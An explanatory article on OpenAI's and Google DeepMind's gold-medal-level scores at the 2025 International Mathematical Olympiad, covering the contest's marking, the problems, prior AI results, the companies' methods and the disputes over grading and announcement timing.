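# OpenAI's gold-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and the dispute over it

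## How the Olympiad works and what AI could do before July 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which teams of pre-university students, recently from more than a hundred countries, write proofs for six hard problems. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, announced that an unreleased AI model had solved five of that year's six problems, according to graders OpenAI had chosen. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score, graded by the IMO's own markers. Both models scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal that year. No AI system was a contestant or received a medal, so "gold-medal level" means only a score at or above that threshold. People then argued about whether OpenAI had announced its result earlier than the organisers wanted, whether its score deserved comparison with a gold medal, and how much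 either result showed about the pace of AI progress.

### The exam and the medals

Each country may send up to six students, who take two exams on consecutive days. Under the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Regulations*, each exam has three problems and lasts four and a half hours, and contestants may bring in only writing and drawing instruments. They work alone and write in their own language. Each solution is scored from zero to seven in whole points.

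Students earn points mainly for their proofs. Some problems state a claim and ask for a proof, while others ask for a number or a formula. On the second kind, a student who finds the right answer but cannot prove it gets at most one point, as the research group Epoch AI (2025) explained in a preview of the contest.

After the marks are in, a jury made up of the team leaders (the mathematicians who accompany each team) sets the medal thresholds so that about half the contestants get a medal, with gold, silver and bronze roughly in the ratio 1:2:3. About one student in twelve therefore gets gold, and the score needed for it depends on the difficulty of the problems. According to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results*, gold required 24 points in 2021 and 29 in 2024. In 2025 it required 35, the highest threshold since 2005.

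The 2025 contest had 630 students from 110 countries, so the ratio would suggest about 52 golds. The jury could not award that number. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Team Score Distribution* ranks students with 35 points joint 27th, so a threshold of 36 would have produced 26 golds, while the actual threshold of 35 produced 72. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) gives a figure of 67, which does not match the official table. Five students had a perfect 42, according to NDTV's *Humans outshine Google and OpenAI AI at prestigious math olympiad*.

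Most of the contestants who won gold at the threshold had full marks on Problems 1 to 5 and zero on Problem 6. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025) list three British gold medallists, all with these marks. Both AI models had the same marks. Losing one point on any of the five solutions would have meant a silver-level score.

### How the markers agree on a score

The IMO's marking process, called coordination, is partly a negotiation. Before the exam, a group under the chief coordinator writes a marking scheme for each problem that sets the points for each kind of partial progress, and the jury approves it. After the exam, each team's leader and deputy leader read their own students' scripts, and coordinators, who are volunteer markers provided by the host, read the same scripts independently. Two coordinators then go through the scripts with the leader and deputy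 and try to settle on a score for each student that both sides will sign. If they can't, the decision goes to the problem captain, who is in charge of marking that problem, then if necessary to the chief coordinator, and finally to the jury.

In *IMO 2024 and 2025*, Evan Chen, who coaches the US team and writes as vEnhance (2025), describes working as a coordinator in both years. Coordinators first try the problem themselves, and they must write the marking scheme before they see any students' papers. In 2025 Chen's group, which had Problem 3, spent a long time arguing over a deduction that Chen thinks never came up. Their scheme didn't cover some mistakes that students did make, such as getting a final constant that was too low because of a small, fixable slip. Chen read about a hundred scripts. The scheme was harsh, and several times Chen had to call over the problem captain to assure a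 team leader that it really was that strict.

Someone outside the IMO could not repeat this process on the same proofs. The marking schemes are confidential, and it is hard to guess how severe one will be. Chen (2025) complained in *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, his rating guide for olympiad problems, that the 2017 scheme for Problem 2 was so generous that many students got four or five points for work well short of a solution. The marks also depend on the leaders' arguments and on discussions among the coordinators and captains, who compare cases to keep the scoring consistent. An anonymous marker stressed both factors in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*. Joseph Myers had raised the issue in the Lean community's online chat on 28 June, before the contest (2025). He argued that a proper comparison with human scores required the same mark schemes, so AI developers should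 already be asking the organisers to let coordinators mark their scripts after the students'.

A complete, correct solution should get seven points under any reasonable marking scheme, and an experienced olympiad mathematician can usually recognise one. The confidential scheme and the comparison with other scripts matter more when a proof has a gap, because graders then have to decide how many points to deduct, if any.

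### The 2025 problems

Chen's rating guide is the usual reference for the difficulty of IMO problems. Its MOHS scale starts at 0, for problems too easy for the IMO, and goes up in steps of 5. A rating of 5 is "very easy", 25 is "medium" and 40 is "hard". A problem rated 50, or "brutal", is about as hard as a timed exam problem can reasonably be, and Chen would expect only a handful of contestants to solve it. These labels are relative to well-trained olympiad students, since most high-school students could not solve even the easy problems. Chen calls the ratings "a whole lot of nonsense" in the same document, and they are one person's opinion.

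The 2025 ratings for problems 1 to 6 were 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50. This was unusual, because an IMO normally has two easy problems, two medium and two hard, with the hard ones in third and sixth place. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), since 2000 only one other IMO had five or more problems rated 25 or lower, and only two other problems were rated 50. Epoch AI argued that a set with nothing rated between 25 and 50 could reveal little about AI progress.

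Problem 3 was the one that turned out easier than expected. It asks for the smallest constant $c$ such that $f(n) \leq cn$ for every positive integer $n$ and every function $f$ from the positive integers to the positive integers for which $f(a)$ divides $b^a - f(b)^{f(a)}$ for all positive integers $a$ and $b$. Because the condition holds for all $a$ and $b$, it helps to try particular values. Setting both equal to $n$ shows that $f(n)$ divides $n^n$. Trying primes shows that, unless $f(n) = n$ everywhere, $f(p) = 1$ for every odd prime $p$. This implies that every value of $f$ is a power of 2 and, with some more work, that $f(n)$ is never more than $4n$. An example in which $f(n)$ equals $4n$ for some $n$ completes the proof that $c = 4$. Chen got up at five in the morning to try the problem, had a full solution on paper by six, and took this as a sign that the medal cut-offs would be high.

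Problem 6 is easier to state. Matilda has a grid of 2025 by 2025 squares and lays rectangular tiles on it, without overlaps, so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. What is the smallest number of tiles she needs? The answer is far lower than the natural guess of 4048. Finding it is hard, and the solver must also prove that no arrangement uses fewer tiles. According to figures on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, six of the 630 students got full marks, 55 got partial marks, and the remaining 569, about 90%, got zero.

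### AI systems before the contest

Students at the IMO write natural-language proofs, meaning ordinary mathematical prose that a person has to check. A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step. The best AI result before 2025 came from formal proofs. At the 2024 IMO, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, solved three problems, and a separate geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points, one short of gold.

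The two systems worked under different conditions from the students. People first translated the problems by hand into a formal language, and the computing took up to three days, while students had four and a half hours for a whole paper. The hardest problem AlphaProof solved was that year's Problem 6, rated 40, which hardly any students solved. A human solver would normally work out general properties of the function in the problem and build on them. AlphaProof instead applied the given condition over and over, in what Epoch AI described as a long and tedious case-by-case analysis. Lean verified that the proof is valid. Both problems AlphaProof failed to solve were in combinatorics, where contestants had less chance of grinding out an answer without an original idea.

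ChatGPT and its competitors are built on large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and can attempt almost any task described in words. By 2025 their developers were using reinforcement learning to make them better at mathematics. In this method, a model makes many attempts at a problem, the attempts are scored, and training strengthens whatever led to the better ones. Scoring is simple when a program can compare a short answer with the correct one. Epoch AI said language models were still poor at proofs because a proof written in prose can't be checked automatically in this way. The best public models could by then solve two of the six problems on the 2025 USAMO, the American national olympiad, which has the same format as the IMO. In May, Google announced that Deep Think, an unreleased mode of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, had solved another of the six, with a difficulty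 rating of 30.

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a project based at ETH Zurich and the INSAIT institute in Sofia, gives the fairest picture of what the public models could do at the IMO itself. The team tests models on new contest problems as soon as they are released, before the solutions can enter any training data. In July 2025 it tested five models that were already on the market.

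Each model had four runs at each IMO problem. In each run, the model wrote 32 proofs and judged them in a knockout tournament, and the winner became its answer. Each model's 24 answers were therefore chosen from 768 proofs. This is a heavy use of test-time compute, the computing used while a model works on a question rather than during training. Two human judges graded each answer without knowing which model had produced it, using a marking scheme that the project's own experts had written to resemble the IMO's.

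Gemini 2.5 Pro came top, with OpenAI's o3 second. Their average marks, next to Chen's ratings, were:

| Problem | Field | MOHS rating | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
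| Total (of 42) | | | 13.3 | 7.0 |

Gemini's total of 13.3 is a little over 31% of the available points, and a student needed 19 for bronze. The marking scheme was not the IMO's, so the total could be off by some points in either direction, but no plausible scheme would bring it close to the 35 needed for gold.

The models struggled with different problems than the students did. No model in the test solved Problem 1, the easiest on the paper for people, while Gemini did best on Problem 3. Epoch AI attributed the failures on Problem 1 to weak spatial intuition. The problem involves lines that cover a triangle of points, and a person can quickly see that removing one side leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. When Gemini had no valid proof, it sometimes cited theorems that do not exist, though less often than it had on the USAMO. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, often gave an answer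 with no argument and averaged 5.0 points.

One of the judges also looked through some of the attempts that the tournaments had eliminated. Many were very weak, and the judge estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without the selection step. That estimate is rough because the judge saw only some of the attempts, but if it is about right, Gemini owed most of its score to the extra attempts and the selection among them. Balunovic and colleagues later added GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August. It scored 16.0 points with the same procedure, three short of bronze.

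## What the OpenAI and Google models did

Neither company published a technical paper with its result. Outsiders know about the two models from their developers' blog posts, social media threads and interviews, and from the proofs.

### OpenAI's experimental model

Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, announced the result in a thread on social media. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the thread's main claims. The model, an experimental large language model without a public name, worked from the official problem statements within the students' time limits, without tools or internet. It wrote natural-language proofs and solved Problems 1 to 5. OpenAI was about to release GPT-5, but Wei said the Olympiad model was a different one. The company did not plan to release anything this good at mathematics for several months.

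Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown made up the core team. In *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, a podcast episode from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Wei said that the ideas had started to come together about six months earlier and that the final push took a couple of months. Brown gave Wei most of the credit. The effort was larger than the team's size suggests because, as Wei acknowledged, the three built on OpenAI's existing models and on the work of the much larger groups that train and run them.

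On Problem 6 the model returned "No answer", although Hsu said the team had used a lot of computing on it. In a post collected in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), a long commentary on both results, Wei wrote that the model "knew" it had no correct solution. Wei counted this as progress, since language models often produce a convincing wrong proof when they have no right one. Brown gave the example of a Stanford mathematics professor who had been emailing Brown the same hard problem with each new reasoning model. The earlier models' answers had always been wrong. The new model could not solve the problem either, but its output stated this.

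Two cases are weak evidence. OpenAI did not explain why its model left Problem 6 blank, and Wei declined to discuss the set-up. A single run may have ended without a solution, or a later selection step may have rejected every attempt.

OpenAI described its method only in outline. Brown called a long proof a hard-to-verify task, unlike a question on the AIME, an American contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. For reinforcement learning to work on proofs, something has to judge the whole argument. Hsu told Scientific American (*Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, 2025) that being able to grade outputs that have no single right answer had contributed a lot to the success. OpenAI did not say whether another model, people or something else graded them in training, which is probably the most important gap in its account.

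The other part of the method was more test-time compute. Brown said that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, thought for seconds, the company's research assistant, Deep Research, for minutes, and the new model for hours. Hsu said that the extra time gave surprisingly large gains on the team's internal tests. The system also ran computations in parallel and had what Brown called a "multi-agent component", which normally means several copies of a model working on one task, but he would not give details. OpenAI did not publish how much compute it used, how many attempts the system made at each problem, or how it arrived at the one proof it submitted.

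### Google's Gemini Deep Think

Google used an advanced version of Gemini's Deep Think mode. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, described it in slightly more detail than OpenAI had given about its own model. Gemini explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before giving a final answer. For the IMO version, Google added reinforcement learning on data from theorem proving and other multi-step problems. It also gave the model a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and included general hints on IMO problems in its instructions. The model worked from the official problem statements, wrote its proofs in prose and finished within the time limit.

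Google's announcement, like OpenAI's, leaves out the computing used, the number of parallel attempts and the rule for combining them. Luong and Lockhart also did not describe what Gemini produced for Problem 6, or make clear whether it could consult the worked solutions during the exam or only learned from them beforehand. Contestants may study old solutions but may not bring them into the exam, so Gemini's conditions would have matched theirs less closely if it could consult solutions during the exam.

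The two companies reported different amounts of preparation for the contest. Jerry Tworek, another OpenAI researcher, wrote that there had been "very little IMO-specific work", while Google described hints written for IMO problems. But OpenAI's model had also had extra mathematical training. Brown said that the preceding months had involved "collecting, curating, and training on high-quality math data", which OpenAI would use for future models too. So when OpenAI called its approach general-purpose, it was describing the training techniques rather than the data, which included a lot of specially selected mathematics.

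### Tao's warning about comparisons

The mathematician Terence Tao responded to the news with a thought experiment in which the leader of a national team could change the conditions of the exam. The leader might give the students days for each problem, or put them in a machine that fits months of thought into four and a half hours. The leader might also rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, allow computer algebra and the internet, or let all six students work on one problem together and share their dead ends. Other options were to suggest promising approaches or submit only the best of the students' six solutions. If none of the solutions were good, the team could withdraw without revealing that it had taken part.

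The students would still have written every proof, but a team that could not reliably win bronze under the normal rules might reliably win gold under some of these conditions. Tao concluded that people should be wary of comparing AI models with students, or with each other, when the competitors had chosen their own test conditions. Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result whose developers had not disclosed their method in advance, and said the remarks were not about any one result.

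The companies' own accounts answer some of the items on this list:

| Change to the exam | OpenAI | Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More time | 4.5 hours per session, with an unknown amount of parallel computing | 4.5-hour limit, with an unknown amount of parallel computing |
| Rewritten questions | No | No |
| Tools, books or internet | No tools, internet or document search | No tools or internet, but a collection of worked solutions |
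| Solvers working together | Several agents, details undisclosed | Parallel attempts that the system combined |
| Hints | None reported | General hints for IMO problems |
| Choosing among solutions | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

Tao's time machine is the best match for what both companies did. A clock can show that a system stopped after four and a half hours, but a thousand copies running for that long do about six months of work between them. (The thousand is only an illustration, since neither company gave a number.)

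*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepts Tao's objections as valid but gives them less weight. It argues that letting AI systems run many attempts at once in a test isn't artificial, because they can do the same in ordinary use. It also argues that nearly all high-school students would score close to zero even with most of the advantages Tao listed. Both points are fair, and they support the claim that the models were very good at these problems. They don't help with the comparisons Tao was writing about, such as whether OpenAI's model was better than Google's, or whether either was as good as a student with the same 35 points.

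### Five problems from a public model

An example of Tao's point appeared within days. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, Huang and Yang (2025) got the public model that had averaged 13.3 points in MathArena's test to solve the same five problems as the two unreleased models. They did this by changing how they used the model, without training it further.

Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) to think before answering. It could use several thousand on a trivial fact, and on IMO problems it nearly always ran out. Huang and Yang therefore split the work into stages. The model first wrote several draft solutions, with instructions to put rigour ahead of the final answer and to report partial results rather than guess. It then got a second full allowance of tokens to review and improve each draft.

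The same model, given a different prompt, then acted as a strict grader. It checked the proof line by line and listed two kinds of faults: critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where a conclusion may be true but the proof does not fully support it. Another step checked this list for false alarms. The model then revised its proof, and the grader read it again. Huang and Yang repeated this cycle, accepting a proof only after it had passed the grader five times and rejecting it if serious faults kept turning up.

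In their experience, the grader rarely missed a critical error, though it sometimes flagged steps that a mathematician would find obvious. They did not measure its accuracy. For Problem 3, they started from 20 drafts, and the loop turned one into a rigorous solution.

The model also had human help on two problems. In the July version of the work, the prompt for Problem 1 suggested induction, and the prompt for Problem 2 suggested analytic geometry, which means turning the figure into coordinates and equations. Huang and Yang argued that these are very general methods that a larger system would have assigned to one of its agents anyway, so the hints mostly saved computing. That is plausible for induction, a standard approach to claims about every whole number. But choosing a method is part of solving an olympiad problem, and the same model had earned no points in MathArena's four runs on Problem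 2. With the hint, Gemini's first attempt was almost correct, with only small calculation mistakes, which the grader caught.

In a later version, from October, Huang and Yang reported solving five problems with each of three public models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5. They matched the companies' count without the companies' new training methods, so the gap between the public models and the July results was partly due to how people ran the models. This does not show that OpenAI or Google used a similar loop.

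### A step from Problem 3

The published proofs give a more direct view of what the models could do. In Problem 3, the condition on the function $f$ is that, for all positive integers $a$ and $b$,

$$f(a) \text{ divides } b^a - f(b)^{f(a)}.$$

The identity, $f(n) = n$, is one such function. An important step is to show that for every other such function, no odd prime divides any value $f(n)$.

The proof in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Deep Think for International Mathematical Olympiad 2025* (2025) begins with the values of $f$ at primes. Setting $a = b = p$ for a prime $p$ shows that $f(p)$ divides $p^p$, so $f(p)$ is either 1 or a power of $p$. Suppose it is not 1. Then $p$ divides $f(p)$, so $p$ divides $b^p - f(b)^{f(p)}$ for every $b$. By Fermat's little theorem, $x^p$ and $x$ leave the same remainder when divided by $p$. Applying this once to $b^p$ and repeatedly to $f(b)^{f(p)}$ shows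 that $p$ divides $b - f(b)$.

If $f(p) > 1$ for infinitely many primes $p$, then all of them divide $b - f(b)$. Only zero has infinitely many prime divisors, so $f(b) = b$ for every $b$.

Otherwise there are finitely many. Let $M$ be their product, or 1 if there are none. Every other prime $q$ has $f(q) = 1$, and taking $b = q$ above shows that $M$ divides $q - 1$. Suppose $M$ is greater than 2, and let $q$ be a prime factor of $M - 1$. Since $M$ and $M - 1$ have no common prime factor, $q$ is one of these other primes, so $M$ divides $q - 1$. But $q - 1$ is positive and smaller than $M$, which is a contradiction. So $M$ is 1 or 2, and $f(q) = 1$ for every odd prime $q$.

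The rest is short. Suppose an odd prime $q$ divides $f(n)$. Put $a = n$ and $b = q$ into the original condition. Because $f(q) = 1$, the condition becomes

$$f(n) \text{ divides } q^n - 1.$$

Since $q$ divides $f(n)$, it divides $q^n - 1$. It also divides $q^n$, so it divides their difference, 1, which is impossible for a prime. So $f(n)$ has no odd prime factor and must be a power of 2.

At this point, Google's version proves that $q$ divides $n$ and gives this as the reason that $q$ divides $q^n$. The first fact is true but unnecessary, since a prime divides every positive power of itself. The outline in the Lean community's *IMO 2025 Q3*, a computer-checked version of the problem, makes the substitution directly.

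Google's proof gets the bound of $4n$ by setting $b = 3$ and counting the factors of 2 in $3^n - 1$ for even $n$. It gives an example that reaches the bound, with $f(4) = 16$. Chen, writing as vEnhance, recalled that basically all correct solutions to this problem passed through the same milestones, so the two models' proofs are more likely to differ in wording than in their main ideas.

The two sets of proofs were worded very differently. Google's has numbered lemmas, separate cases, a conclusion, and statements of what each part will prove, such as "First, we show f(n) is a power of 2 for all n." In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis judged that Google's proofs could go into a textbook with little editing. They likened OpenAI's to an informal talk by an unpractised speaker who keeps muttering reassurances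 about being on the right track.

The models differed in method as well as style on Problem 2, the geometry problem. OpenAI's model turned the figure into algebra and worked through more than 300 lines of it. Google's model gave a geometric argument, using angle bisectors, a parallelogram and some vector calculations. Marcus and Davis considered both proofs correct but thought OpenAI's was a much worse explanation. They also found OpenAI's proofs of Problems 1 and 4 longer and less well organised than Google's.

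Wei agreed that the style was "a little atrocious" and said that the team had not worked on readability. Brown said that ChatGPT could make the proofs more readable while keeping them correct, but that the team posted the originals for transparency.

### Whether the method was general

Marcus and Davis thought OpenAI's claim of generality had too little support. Neither company had explained why its system did so much better than earlier language models, so they saw little reason to expect the same gains on other kinds of problems. They also took the odd prose as a sign that OpenAI's system was not a standard language model, and so doubted that it could be used as widely. Marcus added in a separate post that the new model had scored only slightly more than Google's specialised systems in 2024. Its advantage was supposed to be its generality, but nobody outside the company had seen direct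 evidence of that.

The strange style is weak evidence either way. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct proofs and does little for readability could well produce such text, while *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* treats the style as a reason to believe that OpenAI had done something new. Tworek gave a better reply in a statement reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). He said that the same reinforcement learning system was behind three results that week: the IMO score, a close second place to a human in a programming contest, and ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. If so, the training system was not built for olympiads, but it is still unclear how much the new work on proofs improved anything else.

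The first outside contest was the online AI track of the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, which OpenAI entered in August with a group of general-purpose models. Brown said the best of them was the July IMO model, unmodified. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025), the system had the same limits as the students, five hours and 50 submissions, and only five of the 330 human contestants did better. A year earlier, OpenAI had just missed bronze with a model tuned for programming and an elaborate hand-built system around it. This time it added only another model and a simple rule to choose which solutions to submit.

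This is good evidence that the IMO model could do more than write proofs. It is much weaker evidence about hard-to-verify tasks, because a program can score a contestant's code automatically by running it on test cases. In September, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where they could run code. Willison reported that GPT-5, which was already on sale, solved 11 of them and that an experimental reasoning model solved the last on its ninth submission.

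Proofs are easier to judge than most other hard-to-verify tasks. Wei told Scientific American that mathematics is a good testing ground because experts can usually agree on whether a proof is correct, while readers of a poem will disagree. Success with proofs shows that training can work without an answer key, but not that it can work when competent judges have no shared standard, as is the case for many of the practical tasks that OpenAI hoped to improve.

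Hsu said that OpenAI did not put the new techniques into GPT-5, and GPT-5's later score of 16 points in MathArena's test is consistent with that. Tworek at first expected a release around the end of 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model* reported that he later promised an improved version in the coming months. When Marcus asked whether it would be a specialist model, Tworek answered that OpenAI had never released a narrowly focused model.

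OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) lists the IMO result among the earlier steps toward a newer internal model, which the company was then testing on research-level proofs. OpenAI said it hoped to bring that model's abilities to future public models. None of these statements names a product that contains the July techniques. The public record therefore supports the view that later models built on the IMO model, but it doesn't show which parts of that model reached customers, or when.

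## Who graded the proofs and when results could be announced

The two companies gave their natural-language proofs to different graders, and OpenAI recruited its own. Wei, quoted in *OpenAI Model Wins Gold at International Mathematical Olympiad* (Jackson, 2025), said that three former IMO medallists independently marked the model's proof for each problem and that the score became final once all three agreed. He did not say how far apart their first marks were, and outsiders would have learned more from those marks than from the final agreement.

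Thang Luong of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote Google's own announcement, objected that the medallists had not used the IMO's official guidelines, so nobody could verify the claim to a gold-level score. Luong worked for a competitor, but the objection is fair. The unpublished marking schemes matter most for small slips, and one lost point would have put OpenAI below the gold cutoff. Evan Chen, writing as vEnhance, mentions students whose example function for Problem 3 was right except that they set $f(2) = 8$, which is impossible because $f(2)$ has to divide $2^2$. Chen also recalled that Problem 3 was the cleanest of the six to coordinate and that coordination was rough for most of the others.

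Wei posted the proofs online on the day of the announcement, so sceptics could check them. One participant in a Lean community chat thread begun by Jiang (2025), *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025*, found them so hard to read that the score would depend on how charitable the grader was. Three medallists agreed on full marks for proofs that anyone can download, which is decent evidence that the five solutions are correct, but weaker evidence that the IMO's coordinators would have awarded all 35 points.

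### What the IMO confirmed about Google's score

IMO coordinators marked Google's proofs, and Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the score of 35. Joseph Myers had called for this kind of marking in June. He had also wanted the AI itself to choose which of its attempts to submit, with a limit on length like the one human stamina imposes. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, agreed that a system should hand in one solution, rather than a hundred from which its developers pick the best.

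A coordinator cannot tell from a finished proof who chose it. Dolinar made this clear in a closing-day statement on the morning of 19 July, before either company had announced anything. A participant copied the statement into Jiang's thread. Dolinar said the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of computing, any human involvement and whether anyone could reproduce the results. It could say only that a correct proof is valid whoever or whatever produces it.

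The confirmation therefore covers only the text of five proofs and the marks they earned. Invigilators can vouch that a student followed the exam rules, but nobody at the IMO could do the same for Google's model. Google's statements that its model kept to the time limit and had no internet access have not been independently verified, and neither have OpenAI's statements about its own model.

Some of the markers thought that even "officially graded" was too strong. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by an Australian volunteer who helped to set and grade the exam, calls such claims "misrepresentations at best". The volunteer argued that asking a couple of coordinators to verify some proofs is very different from grading through channels endorsed by all the officials, including those who led the problem setting and coordination. The post also says that at the dinner after the closing ceremony, employees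 of an AI company other than OpenAI brought laptops to graders and asked them to mark their model's solutions on the spot. Another marker, writing anonymously, gave a similar account of company representatives at the party. Neither marker named the company.

Google had used the disputed phrase a day before the volunteer's post. In a note on Luong and Lockhart's announcement, Simon Willison quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as writing that IMO coordinators and experts had "officially graded and certified" the results. Hassabis added that Google was in the first group of companies to receive such grading. His statement responds to the doubt about official status but does not address the laptops.

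Dolinar's confirmation supports Hassabis on the main point, because a score endorsed by the IMO's president is more than a private favour from two or three markers. The volunteer's complaint still has some merit, since neither Hassabis nor Dolinar described how much of the usual coordination process Google's proofs went through. For a complete proof, though, the amount of coordination should not change the mark.

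A larger gap in the evidence is that results from systems that did badly may be missing. The closing-day statement mentions several companies that privately tested unreleased models on the 2025 problems, and each could decide afterwards whether to publish. The IMO, by contrast, publishes all of the students' scores, including zeros. Buzzard had worried about this kind of selective publication in June. The Spanish newspaper El País later quoted a coordinator on a failed AI answer to Problem 5, without naming the system. The announced scores show what the best entries could do, but they are little evidence of how a typical entry did.

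### From the first invitation to 28 July

The IMO coordinated officially with AI developers for the first time at the 2025 contest, according to the Reuters report in The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025). It did not make the arrangements public in advance. Buzzard had emailed the organisers to suggest an official Lean translation of the problems and got no reply. On 28 June Buzzard wrote of being nervous about "possible chaos" in July. Myers predicted that companies would rush to announce their results while many of the people able to comment were busy at the IMO or travelling home from Australia.

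| Date in 2025 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| About May | The IMO emails OpenAI about a formal (Lean) event, and OpenAI declines |
| 16 July | The organisers meet AI companies |
| About 17 July | Coordinators object to the arrangements |
| 19 July, morning | The IMO issues its closing-day statement |
| 19 July, about 6pm in Queensland (1am Pacific time) | OpenAI announces its score |
| 19 July, evening | Company staff approach graders at the closing party |
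| 20 July | Harmonic, a start-up that tests its AI in Lean, makes public the Board's request to wait until 28 July |
| 21 July | Google announces its score, with the IMO's permission |
| 28 July | Harmonic announces its result |

The coordinators' objections soon came up at another contest, the International Olympiad in Informatics. Minutes of the committee that runs it, published by IOI (2025), record that one member, Benjamin Burton, warned about the "immense backlash" at the IMO. The main concerns were a lack of transparency, too little advance notice, and a wish to keep the emphasis on the students' performances.

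The clearest evidence for the embargo is a post by Harmonic, quoted by Ars Technica in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*. Harmonic wrote that the IMO Board had asked it, "along with the other leading AI companies that participated", to hold its results until 28 July. Reuters also reported that the IMO's judges had certified some companies' results and asked those companies to publish on that date. According to Ars Technica, Google had planned to announce its results on 28 July but did so earlier because of OpenAI's announcement.

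Harmonic kept to the original date. Its proofs raised fewer questions about grading because they were in Lean. Myers had pointed out in June that with such proofs, people only need to check that the formal statement matches the real problem.

### Whether OpenAI announced before the ceremony ended

The most serious accusation was that OpenAI had announced its result before the closing ceremony, where the students received their medals. Mikhail Samin, citing an IMO coordinator, spread this accusation widely in posts on X. (Jackson's article mistakenly calls Samin OpenAI's former chief technology officer.) Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that an organiser had asked the company to wait until the ceremony was over, and that it had done so.

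Brown was almost certainly right that the post came after the ceremony. The Australian volunteer, who was angry with OpenAI, said it went up within an hour after the students received their medals. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* places it between the ceremony and the party. Myers, another critic, complained that it came before the closing party but never claimed that it came before the ceremony.

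Samin may have confused the two events. Samin wrote that the coordinator thought OpenAI had been "rude and inappropriate". Myers wrote the same thing in the Lean chat, so the two accounts may well come from one person.

### Whether anyone had told OpenAI about 28 July

Here the accounts conflict, and no published email or letter settles the matter.

In his fullest account, which Willison quoted, Brown wrote that OpenAI spoke to a member of the IMO Board before posting, and that the member asked it to wait until after the award ceremony. He wrote that nobody ever asked for a later date. About two months earlier, by his account, the IMO had emailed OpenAI about a formal version of the contest, and OpenAI had declined because it was working on reasoning in natural language. Brown said nobody ever offered it a natural-language option.

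Hassabis said the Board's request was to "all AI labs", but Harmonic's wording covered only the companies that had taken part. Myers did not think OpenAI was among the companies that had agreed to cooperate with the IMO on testing, and doubted that any of the 91 coordinators in Queensland had marked its proofs. Under Harmonic's wording, the embargo might not have applied to OpenAI.

Dolinar gave an account less favourable to OpenAI, telling El País in March 2026 that it was among the companies the IMO had invited and that it had not responded. Brown's statement that OpenAI declined is hard to reconcile with this if both meant the same invitation. If the IMO sent a second invitation later, perhaps for natural-language entries, both accounts could be true. Such an invitation is plausible, because Google's case shows that the IMO was willing to grade prose proofs by July. But that doesn't establish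 that OpenAI received one, or that an invitation to take part would have said when results could be published.

In the reply that Ars Technica quoted, Brown wrote "We weren't in touch with IMO" and described the contact as one organiser, whom Brown later identified as a Board member. Since the 28 July request came from the Board, one of its members would probably have known about it, so it is odd that the conversation ended with a request to wait only a few hours. The member may have assumed that the date applied only to participants, or may not have felt able to set terms for a company outside the arrangement. It is also possible that one side misremembers the conversation.

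The evidence does not show that OpenAI knew about the 28 July date and ignored it, so it does not support calling OpenAI's post a broken embargo.

### Whether OpenAI should have waited anyway

Myers thought OpenAI should have waited, whatever anyone had told it. At the closing party, Myers discussed the announcement with Ria van Huffel, the IMO's secretary general, who was happy for Myers to pass on the general sense of the jury and coordinators. They considered it rude for AI developers to announce results so close to the contest, when attention should be on the students. Myers wrote that coordinators generally thought companies should wait at least a week after the closing ceremony, which would have meant 26 July at the earliest, two days before the Board's date.

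Resentment of AI companies had other causes too. According to Myers, AI companies' web crawlers had apparently overloaded the system coordinators used to enter scores, and the organisers had to take down the public live scoreboard. Myers saw the announcement as part of the same habit of taking things without regard for others.

OpenAI's defence is that it had no further obligations to the IMO. The problems were public once the students had sat the exams, and anyone could try them and publish the result. Google and Harmonic had made an arrangement with the IMO, and Google gained the valuable benefit of having the IMO's president confirm its score. OpenAI got no such endorsement. It asked an organiser what to do and complied with the request.

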